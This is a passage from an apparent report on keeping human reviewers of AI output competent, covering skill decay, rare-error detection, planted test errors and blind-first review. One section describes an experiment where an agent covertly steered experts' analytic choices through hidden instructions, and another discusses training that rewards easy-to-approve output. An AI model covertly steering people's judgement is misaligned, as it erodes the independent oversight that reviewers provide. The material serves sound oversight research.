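"Skill" covers several abilities, and they may not fade together. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots and found that hand-flying held up better than the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. However, Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their study, cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that heavy automation has also reduced pilots' manual skills. Reviewing scans or benefit claims depends on thinking rather than manual skill, so if Casner's pattern carries over to such work, the abilities reviewers need would fade first.

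Experiments with language models point in a similar direction, though most of the participants were learning or practising something instead of doing a job they had mastered. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

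The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether programmers could spot and explain faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. The debugging gap matters for reviewers because their job is to notice when something is wrong. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers also report that when they work with AI, they use a debugger less, break problems down less and read less documentation. These self-reports show lost practice at most, and some of that practice may no longer be needed.

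Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger experiments with people recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants had an AI assistant for a set of problems, then lost it without warning and solved three more alone. The rest worked without AI throughout. The table gives the results alongside Shen and Tamkin's. Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between the groups in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

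| People analysed and unaided test | Had used AI | Had not used AI | Size of the gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 programmers, quiz on a new library | 50% | 67% | 0.74 |
| 305 people, fractions | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| 585 people, fractions | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| 168 people, reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

The second fractions experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants could use AI to meet that minimum, so more of them stayed in the AI group and lowered its test score. The second experiment screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap between the groups shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

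People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the test problems, against 11% in the other group, and in the reading experiment they skipped 8% against 1%. The difference in the second experiment, 10% against 7%, could have been chance. Participants received the same pay whether they answered correctly, incorrectly or not at all. A radiologist or a benefits officer has stronger reasons to persist, although someone reviewing file after file from a system that is nearly always right might be tempted to stop looking closely.

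How people used the AI seems to have made a difference. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Shen and Tamkin found a wider spread when they sorted their AI users into six patterns of behaviour. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or otherwise tried to understand the code, and from 24% to 39% in the other three.

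These comparisons are weaker than the main results because participants chose how to use the AI. More motivated people may have asked better questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who had access to AI but didn't use it did best, solving 89%, which suggests that the groups differed in more than their use of AI.

These experiments are good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, but they don't show that a specialist with 20 years' experience forgets how to do it. Liu and colleagues ran sessions of about 15 minutes, tested people immediately afterwards, and don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. The people without AI had also spent the session practising, so they were better prepared for the test.

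In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to describe the loss of skill as *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend more to others. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it will need when the tool is absent or wrong.

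In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. Some skills can be lost without harm once technology makes them unnecessary. But surgeons could tell from how their patients did whether the newer methods worked. Where an error takes years to come to light, or never does, somebody has to know the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and better technology does not obviously remove that need.

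### People who never learn the work

A trainee who starts after the system has taken over may never acquire the skill to do the work, which some researchers call *never-skilling*. Every long-lived review programme will face this problem. If the five reviewers in the running example each have 20 years left to work, the organisation will by then have to replace all five with people who never did the job before the system arrived. Bainbridge had the same worry about process plants.

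The evidence is stronger for learners than for experts, because experiments have tested learning directly. Besides Shen and Tamkin's work, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never learn to tell when it is wrong. The review found no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

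In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners at after-school coding camps in Canada worked faster and better with an AI code generator, and did no worse afterwards when they had to code without it. That AI was far less capable than current models, and beginners today can hand over much more of the work. The result is still a reason to doubt that every use of AI stops people from learning.

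The Norwegian trial's results are harder to interpret for trainees than for experts. The less experienced endoscopists showed no loss after using AI, but their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and one might have hoped they would improve in that time. The trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, so we can't tell from it whether AI slowed their learning. It may not have, since their detection rates might have levelled off anyway. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies.

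An organisation could easily miss the problem, since a trainee with AI may produce the same work as one who could do it alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover many people but mostly show them applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are gaining new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper claims only that the usual data would be poor at revealing whether AI is eroding learning across the workforce, not that this is already happening.

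One way to check whether people keep their skills when they use AI is to test them without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that does not enforce restrictions on AI, with results from elite contests where AI is banned. The patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it as a substitute for practice. The data are correlational, and contest programmers are an unusual group. But an employer that hires reviewers based on their AI-assisted work has no similar way to exclude people who use AI as a substitute.

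### Does overseeing a system make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. Someone supervising an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives than someone doing the work. Approving the agent's requests becomes routine, and the supervisor ends up as unready to step in as Bainbridge's plant operators.

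They add that the damage could spread to the system itself, because developers often train AI on human feedback. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour output that is easy to approve. Supervisors would then have even less reason to look closely. This is a prediction, not an observed effect, but it matters to any organisation that uses its reviewers' verdicts to update the system under review.

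Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also set out the objection that the effects on people's thinking are real but modest, and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, designs based on today's findings would address a temporary problem.

They make three replies. First, users have to authorise an agent's actions, and following its many-step plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a page returned by a search engine. Second, people increasingly report trouble staying attentive, and recordings of brain activity have shown weaker connectivity in people using language models. Third, agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt, and some improvements increase the frequency of the errors that supervisors have to catch.

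The first reply is sound, but it explains why supervising an agent is difficult, not why a supervisor would get worse at it over time. It also applies less to someone who reviews finished X-rays or benefit decisions one at a time. The second relies on self-reports and on a study of essay writing that Liu and colleagues list among those with small samples. Weaker connectivity while people use a tool does not show that they will perform worse without it. The third is plausible, given how much agents have improved in the past year, but it depends on a forecast of how fast people adapt, which nobody has measured.

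The evidence for the objection is no better. People may have learned when to trust search engines, but they could usually find out when a search had misled them. A reviewer who encounters a real error about once in five years has little chance to learn that way.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi report no experiment, and most of the research they draw on concerns people using AI to do a task, not people whose job is to check its output. An employer could test their claim by planting errors in the work reviewers check, starting in their first month, and measuring whether they catch fewer after a year or two. A falling catch rate would support the claim if the errors stayed equally hard to spot and a comparison group still doing the work unaided did not also decline.

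## How much review, and of what kind, keeps a person competent?

No published trial appears to have tested whether reviewing a retained sample, whether 2% of outputs or any other share, keeps reviewers competent. The nearest evidence concerns trainees who stopped practising and people who search for rare things. In the running example, each reviewer's 40 hours and 400 outputs a year may be enough to keep up a skill, but one real error in about five years is probably too few to keep anyone looking for errors.

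### Checking an answer and working one out

A reviewer can check a finished answer, or work the case out from scratch and then compare answers. These may exercise different skills, because checking depends largely on recognising that something is wrong, while working the case out requires producing the answer. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) cites earlier research in which people's ability to recognise something was often unrelated to their ability to recall it. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) left recognition tests out of its review of practical skills, because picking out the right procedure doesn't show that a person could carry it out.

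Nobody seems to have compared experts who check a system's answers with experts who do the same cases themselves by testing both groups unaided a year later. In the fractions experiment, people who had asked an AI for hints later did better alone than people who had asked for answers, but that experiment is only loosely comparable.

Arthur and colleagues also found that people kept more of a skill when the later test resembled the original training. The average loss was 0.94 standard deviations under similar conditions and 2.07 under different ones, although the second figure rests on only four data points. If the pattern holds for reviewers, confirming answers mainly prepares them to do more of the same. Reviewers who may have to take the work back, or write the reference answers for the next accuracy test, need practice doing the work themselves.

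*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that reviewers must be able to do the task unaided to review it competently, and recommends scheduling practice instead of hoping that review will provide it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that overseers regularly do the task without AI. Neither paper specifies how much practice is enough.

### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles about people who learned something and then went without using it. The table shows how much they had lost, on average, after each length of time.

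| Time without use | Average loss (standard deviations) | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

(The paper's summary gives 1.4 for more than a year.) The losses are large but don't grow steadily, probably because each row combines different tasks and different people. Average losses were larger for cognitive tasks (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75). About 88% of the data points came from laboratory studies, so most of these people had far less invested in the skill than a radiologist does.

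*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and much larger meta-analysis, draws on 457 reports about skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month without use. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Reading files or scans involves little movement, and Arthur and colleagues' results suggest that such skills could fade faster. However, skills learned in training for real jobs may fade less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research relevant to workplaces, reports an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear link with the length of non-use.

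All of these averages describe people who mostly stopped practising, whereas reviewers with a retained sample only practise less. Tatel's dissertation, apparently an earlier version of the 2025 analysis, compares the two. In studies where people could occasionally perform the task, their accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations less per month, which is most of the overall average decline of 0.08.

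This is the most encouraging result for a small sample, but it is weak evidence. Only a tenth of the accuracy results came from such studies, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. "Occasional" practice had no fixed amount, and it did not slow the loss of speed.

A reviewer in the example reads about eight outputs a week, which is probably enough practice to stay competent at ordinary cases. Unusual cases come up less often. The reviewer would see a type of case that makes up 0.5% of outputs about once every six months, and one that makes up 0.1% about once every two and a half years. An organisation can shorten these gaps by including more of the unusual cases in the sample, provided it reweights the results when it estimates the error rate. It should also spread the reviewer's 40 hours across the year, because doing them all in one week would leave 51 weeks without practice.

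### What professions require

Some professions set a minimum amount of recent practice.

| Who | Minimum | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|
| US radiologists who read mammograms | 960 examinations in 24 months | 480 |
| Readers in England's NHS breast screening programme | 5,000 examinations a year | 5,000 |
| US pilots who carry passengers | 3 take-offs and 3 landings in the past 90 days | 12 of each |
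| Reviewers in the example | No rule; they read 400 outputs | 400 |

None of these minimums seems to come from an experiment that varied the amount of practice. The evidence on mammography is observational. Esserman and colleagues (2002) found that British radiologists and high-volume American ones did better on a set of test films than low-volume Americans. Buist and colleagues (2011), who studied 120 American radiologists in ordinary practice, found that those who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms but detected about the same share of cancers. Good readers may attract more work, which would make practice look more useful than it is. The research evidently does not settle what the minimum should be, since two countries with access to it have set minimums that differ tenfold.

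The American rule requires pilots to have handled the controls themselves, not just watched, but the three landings it requires are a narrow test. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying held up better than their thinking, which suggests that the landings exercise the more durable part of the skill. Pilots who fly on instruments must meet a separate requirement, which includes six instrument approaches in six months.

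The reviewer in the example reads 400 cases a year, a little below the American minimum for mammograms and 8% of the British one. These figures understate the gap, because cancers are more common in mammograms than system errors are in the reviewer's cases. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied an American screening service where about 0.3% of mammograms showed cancer. At that rate, a radiologist would see one or two cancers a year at the American minimum and 15 at the British one. The reviewer in the example would see one system error in five years.

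### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

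Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work. The session also differed from ordinary work in that the radiologists knew they were in a study, but one would expect people to try harder when they think the patients are real.

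Most errors in the example would be rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports on an airport-screening game in which some illegal items appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches. Players found 27% of these items, compared with 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If reviewers in the example caught only 27% of errors, their chance of finding at least one in a year would fall from 63% to about 24%. A specialist who spends six minutes on a case should do better than someone playing a game, but nobody has measured how much better.

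*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high, and few of the studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports one lesion-search experiment in which radiologists and novices did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

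Caruso and colleagues separated two reasons why someone might miss a target. The person may be unable to tell targets from harmless items, or may be able to tell them apart but want more evidence before reporting one. Researchers measure these separately as sensitivity (d′) and the decision criterion (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets people report, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases they report, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher criterion, c, means people need more evidence before they report something. Across the studies, the rarity of targets raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations and had no significant effect on sensitivity.

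At work, the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues had a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. In the later session, the rates were 88% and 27%, which gives a d′ of 1.79 and a c of −0.28. By this rough calculation, which pools all the readers, they were more reluctant to report cancer at work than in the later session, and less able to tell cases with cancer from cases without it.

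A reviewer with a high criterion can still spot errors but seldom flags them. More practice on the same stream of nearly perfect outputs won't help, and may strengthen the expectation that nothing is wrong, so the organisation has to change what the reviewer expects to find.

One way to give reviewers more to find is to have them read each X-ray before seeing the system's answer. They are then looking for disease, rather than for system errors that occur once in 2,000 outputs. If 5% of the X-rays show disease, a reviewer who reads 400 a year would see 20 cases without anyone planting errors.

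### Planting known errors

Most other attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that one, they inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people whether they had been right, but people also raised more false alarms.

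Airports use a similar method called *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener reports it, the software immediately reveals that the threat was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Many countries require the method, mainly for training and monitoring, and Becker and colleagues suggest it may also help screeners find real threats. It doesn't guarantee detection, though. *Individual differences* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, but it is unclear how closely the missed items resembled the projected ones.

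Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest when planted targets help. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary images contained a T, and in one condition the researchers mixed in another 50 images that each contained a T. In that condition, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images without raising significantly more false alarms.

When students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking showed that students looked more at items that resembled the planted letter but did not inspect more items overall. Planting misread forms may therefore train reviewers to look for misread forms but do little to help them notice a wrong date.

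Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reported a less favourable result. They compared two readers per image with a single reader who also received many extra images containing a known target, to equalise the workload. The extra images raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with tumour-like shapes, the single readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same as the pairs'. Chen and Howe said they could not recommend a clinical trial. Their participants were not radiologists, though, and they note that bursts of frequent targets had improved sensitivity among professional cytologists and baggage screeners.

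#### Seeding one case in twenty

In the example, a seeding rate of 5% gives each reviewer 20 known errors among 400 cases, or about one every two and a half weeks. An organisation could run the scheme as follows:

1. Collect errors that earlier versions of the system made, or have specialists alter correct outputs, and agree on the right answer for each.
2. Disguise them. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names and identification numbers, with matching histories.
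3. Mix them into the ordinary work at random. Reviewers should know that the scheme exists, but not which cases are part of it.
4. Block every planted output from taking effect, so that nobody receives a false diagnosis or loses a benefit.
5. Once the reviewer has recorded a decision, reveal that the case was planted and show the right answer, whether or not the reviewer caught the error.
6. Record the catches and misses, along with any objections to correct outputs.
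7. Retire cases after use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping such sets secret and rotating them.

If the planted errors replace live cases, the five reviewers read 1,900 live outputs a year instead of 2,000, and their chance of seeing at least one real error falls only from 63% to 61%. About 5% of what they read then contains an error, planted or real. If reviewers respond to planted errors as they would to real ones, interpolating between Wolfe and colleagues' results suggests they would miss roughly 20% of errors at that rate, instead of 30% or more. No study has shown that 5% is enough. Becker and colleagues planted targets in about 17% of images, and Evans and colleagues' radiologists still missed 30% of cancers when planted cases brought cancers to about 1% of all cases.

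#### What feedback does

Telling reviewers the true answer after every case could make them worse at catching rare errors. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger, by nearly a full standard deviation, in studies that gave feedback after each case. They attribute this to people coming to expect nothing after repeatedly hearing that there was nothing to find. However, Arthur and colleagues cite research that links missing or inadequate feedback to greater loss of skill.

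An organisation can avoid this by giving prompt feedback on planted errors and on objections, without confirming each correct output. Periodic summaries may also be safe, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given in blocks. Those results all came from one publication, however. Becker and colleagues' final experiment suggests that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common and that the feedback matters less, though reviewers still need feedback to learn what they missed.

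#### Measuring each reviewer

Planted errors also provide a catch rate for each reviewer, but with only 20 per reviewer a year, the rate is imprecise. A reviewer who catches 18 has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If all five reviewers together catch 90 out of 100, their true average could plausibly be from about 82% to 95%.

Suppose that the organisation investigates whenever a reviewer misses five or more of the 20.

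| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of an investigation that year |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 99% |

The rule detects a collapse well but often misses a slow decline. With five reviewers who all catch 90%, there is also a 20% chance that at least one triggers an investigation in a given year. A reviewer with five misses should therefore get more test cases before anyone draws conclusions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

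Judging a reviewer requires the false objection rate as well as the catch rate, since a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted error. Almost all live outputs are correct, so they can be used to estimate how often a reviewer objects without cause. If reviewers wrongly object to 1% of them, the organisation has to adjudicate 19 false objections a year for about one real error.

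A planted error in the system's answer tests whether the reviewer will contradict the system. Testing unaided skill requires cases with known answers and no system output. Someone who finds a tumour unaided but accepts the system's "normal" on a similar image has kept the skill but is showing automation bias. A yearly test of 60 unaided cases would take six hours, and a reviewer who got 54 right would have a true accuracy between about 80% and 96%. The test would show reviewers at their best, because Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a test session than at work. An organisation therefore needs planted errors as well as the yearly test, to see how reviewers perform on an ordinary day.

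#### How seeding can go wrong

Reviewers may learn to spot the planted cases. In the study by Evans and colleagues, no radiologist reported recognising one, but each saw only about eight. A permanent scheme would give reviewers years to notice an odd date format or a recurring kind of mistake.

Even if planted errors are perfectly disguised, a reviewer who finds an error may assume it was planted and not argue very hard for the objection. In the example, reviewers meet 100 planted errors for every real one, so that assumption would be right 99% of the time. Immediate feedback helps because the reviewer learns when an error was not planted, and the organisation can then send the case to adjudication.

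Measuring reviewers can also change how they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the results to judge performance, and that people tend to game any measure that becomes a target. A reviewer who fears for their job has a reason to object to anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate and add cases to the adjudication queue.

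A high catch rate may also say little about the system's real errors if the planted ones are easier to see. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a check for this:

coincident-failure ratio = (share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss) ÷ (share of independently planted errors that they miss)

If reviewers miss 10% of the errors that specialists invented but 30% of those the system made, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean they miss both kinds equally often. A ratio well above 1 would mean they tend to go wrong on the same cases as the system, and more practice of the same kind might not change that. Reviewing the example's sample would turn up only about one real error a year, so the organisation would have to collect real errors from accuracy tests, complaints and earlier versions of the system.

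## How can reviewers reach a view of their own?

A reviewer who sees the system's answer before looking at the case may agree because they checked it or because they took it as their starting point, and their signature doesn't show which. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the system is right if they would often accept a wrong answer too. A reviewer who accepts 99% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones is about five times as likely to agree when the system is right as when it is wrong, so their agreement is useful evidence. If they accept 90% of the wrong ones, they are only 1.1 times as likely to agree when it is right, and the organisation learns almost nothing from their agreement, however skilled they are.

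Automation bias makes people check less. *Anchoring*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, also affects people who do check, because it keeps their judgement close to the first answer they saw. A radiologist who opens an X-ray already labelled "normal" may examine it carefully and still mostly notice what fits the label. Telling reviewers to take more care might reduce automation bias, but it is less clear why that would reduce anchoring.

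Experience doesn't seem to protect people from being swayed by what they are shown. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices that estate agents saw. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, anchored to those prices as heavily as students did. Although the students admitted it, most of the agents denied it. In another study of 50 professional mammography readers, the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six is a very small group, but AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that physicians also anchored to wrong AI suggestions after 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors.

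Some experts resist AI advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, none of the five cardiologists consistently accepted an AI's advice on heart ultrasound scans. But those who accepted more of it generally improved more, so resisting it was not a sign of better judgement.

### An agent with a hidden preference

In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly measured deference among experts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, to analyse data with an AI agent. The analysis was meant to help a fictional farming cooperative decide whether to expand or end an advisory programme. The analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that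 one choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost.

A separate coin flip for each analyst and choice decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

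The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation therefore can't learn by asking its reviewers how much a system influences them.

KIberblick's German account of the study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side on 77% of the decisions. Many of those analysts probably had no opinion yet. But analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

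Because both options were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake, and the 86% does not measure how often experts miss errors. The agent's help was also valuable. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% in a small group that worked without it. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. The 86% figure could be much lower in an organisation where the agent had no such instructions and the reviewers knew the subject.

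Even an agent without hidden instructions may have preferences. In a supplementary test, an unmodified agent chose the same combination of options in 91% of 123 runs. According to Heil (2026) in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss concludes from this that if three departments use the same AI system and recommend the same investment, their agreement may reflect shared premises rather than three independent evaluations. The same is true of three reviewers who all start from one system's answer.

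### Does deciding first help?

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think. The 199 participants, recruited online, saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

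When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three slower designs combined and 49% for people working without AI. Across all questions, people did about as well with the slower designs (57%) as with the immediate ones (56%), and both groups did better than people working without AI (42%). Participants who liked and trusted the AI less tended to do better when it was wrong, so an organisation shouldn't choose a review design by asking reviewers which one they prefer.

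*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with medical participants. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI labelling the sounds had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, its labels were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

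Half the participants saw the AI's label before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording and rated their confidence first, then saw the label and could change their answer. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Overall, deciding first made no significant difference. In the last block, the participants who decided first got 52% right and the others 65%.

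Every label in that block was wrong, so every wrong answer matched the AI's. The group that decided first ended up with the AI's answer 48% of the time, and the other group 35%. The difference between the groups changed significantly from block to block (p = 0.037), but a rough test of the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09. There is no sign that deciding first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

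Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

The accuracy of the participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the label, did not change significantly over the four blocks. In the last three blocks, it was higher than the accuracy of the answers they gave with the AI's help. The mismatched pictures alone are unlikely to have caused the fall in the accuracy of the AI-assisted answers in the last block, because the participants had the same pictures when they gave their first answers. They could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

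| | Buçinca and colleagues | Schlicker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 people recruited online | 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students |
| AI accuracy | 75% throughout | 90%, 60%, 50%, then 0% |
| What the AI provided | A suggestion with an explanation | "Normal" or "abnormal" |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, answer shown immediately | 8% | 65% (last block) |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, after deciding first | 27% (pooled with two other designs) | 52% (last block) |
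| Unaided answers | 49% correct when the AI was wrong | More accurate than aided answers in the last three blocks |

### Why the results differ

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs after finding no significant differences between them, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first. Their participants also had more room to improve, because people who saw the meal suggestions immediately nearly always failed when the AI was wrong. The physicians who saw the label first still rejected most of the wrong labels in the last block.

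Participants in the meal experiment could also check the AI's reasoning, because it listed the ingredients it had recognised. Its errors came from overlooking an ingredient visible in the photograph, so someone who had already picked out the bread could see that the AI had missed it. The physicians were given only a one-word label, so they had to choose between it and their own impression.

The physicians had good reason to defer to the AI, because its stated accuracy was 96% and they did not know that this was no longer true. Suppose that the stated figure was correct, that a physician alone is right 80% of the time, and that the physician and the AI make errors independently. When they disagree, either the AI is right and the physician wrong (0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192), or the reverse (0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032). The AI would then be right in 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.032), or about 86%, of their disagreements.

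Schlicker and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they call tentative. In the group that decided first, physicians' confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy had not dropped.

A retained review sample exists partly to detect when a system's accuracy figure is out of date. Reviewers can't do this well if they revise their answers because of that figure. In both experiments, when the AI was wrong, people were most often right if they had answered without it. An organisation should therefore keep each reviewer's first answer and treat any mismatch with the system as an objection, even if the reviewer has second thoughts.

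### Blind-first review, step by step

Neither experiment tested such a procedure as a whole, but together they suggest how to design one.

1. **Select cases at random.** Draw them from all the outputs, whatever the system concluded, so that the selection doesn't give away its answer.
2. **Withhold the answer.** Hide everything that reveals it, including confidence scores, highlighted areas and any letter already sent to the patient or claimant.
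3. **Record a judgement.** The reviewer answers in the same terms as the system, gives a main reason and rates their confidence. The software then locks the entry.
4. **Reveal the system's answer.** If it includes an explanation, the reviewer can now check that against the case.
5. **Ask for reasons for any change.** "The system disagreed" isn't enough. The reviewer should point to something in the case that they had missed or misread.
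6. **Send mismatches to adjudication.** The software does this from the locked first answer, so a reviewer cannot withdraw an objection by changing their mind.
7. **Store the record.** Keep both answers, the reasons, the times and the version of the system.

The sixth step creates work. In the running example, if reviewers get 5% of cases wrong when they work alone, 2,000 reviews will produce about 100 mismatches, nearly all caused by reviewers' mistakes.

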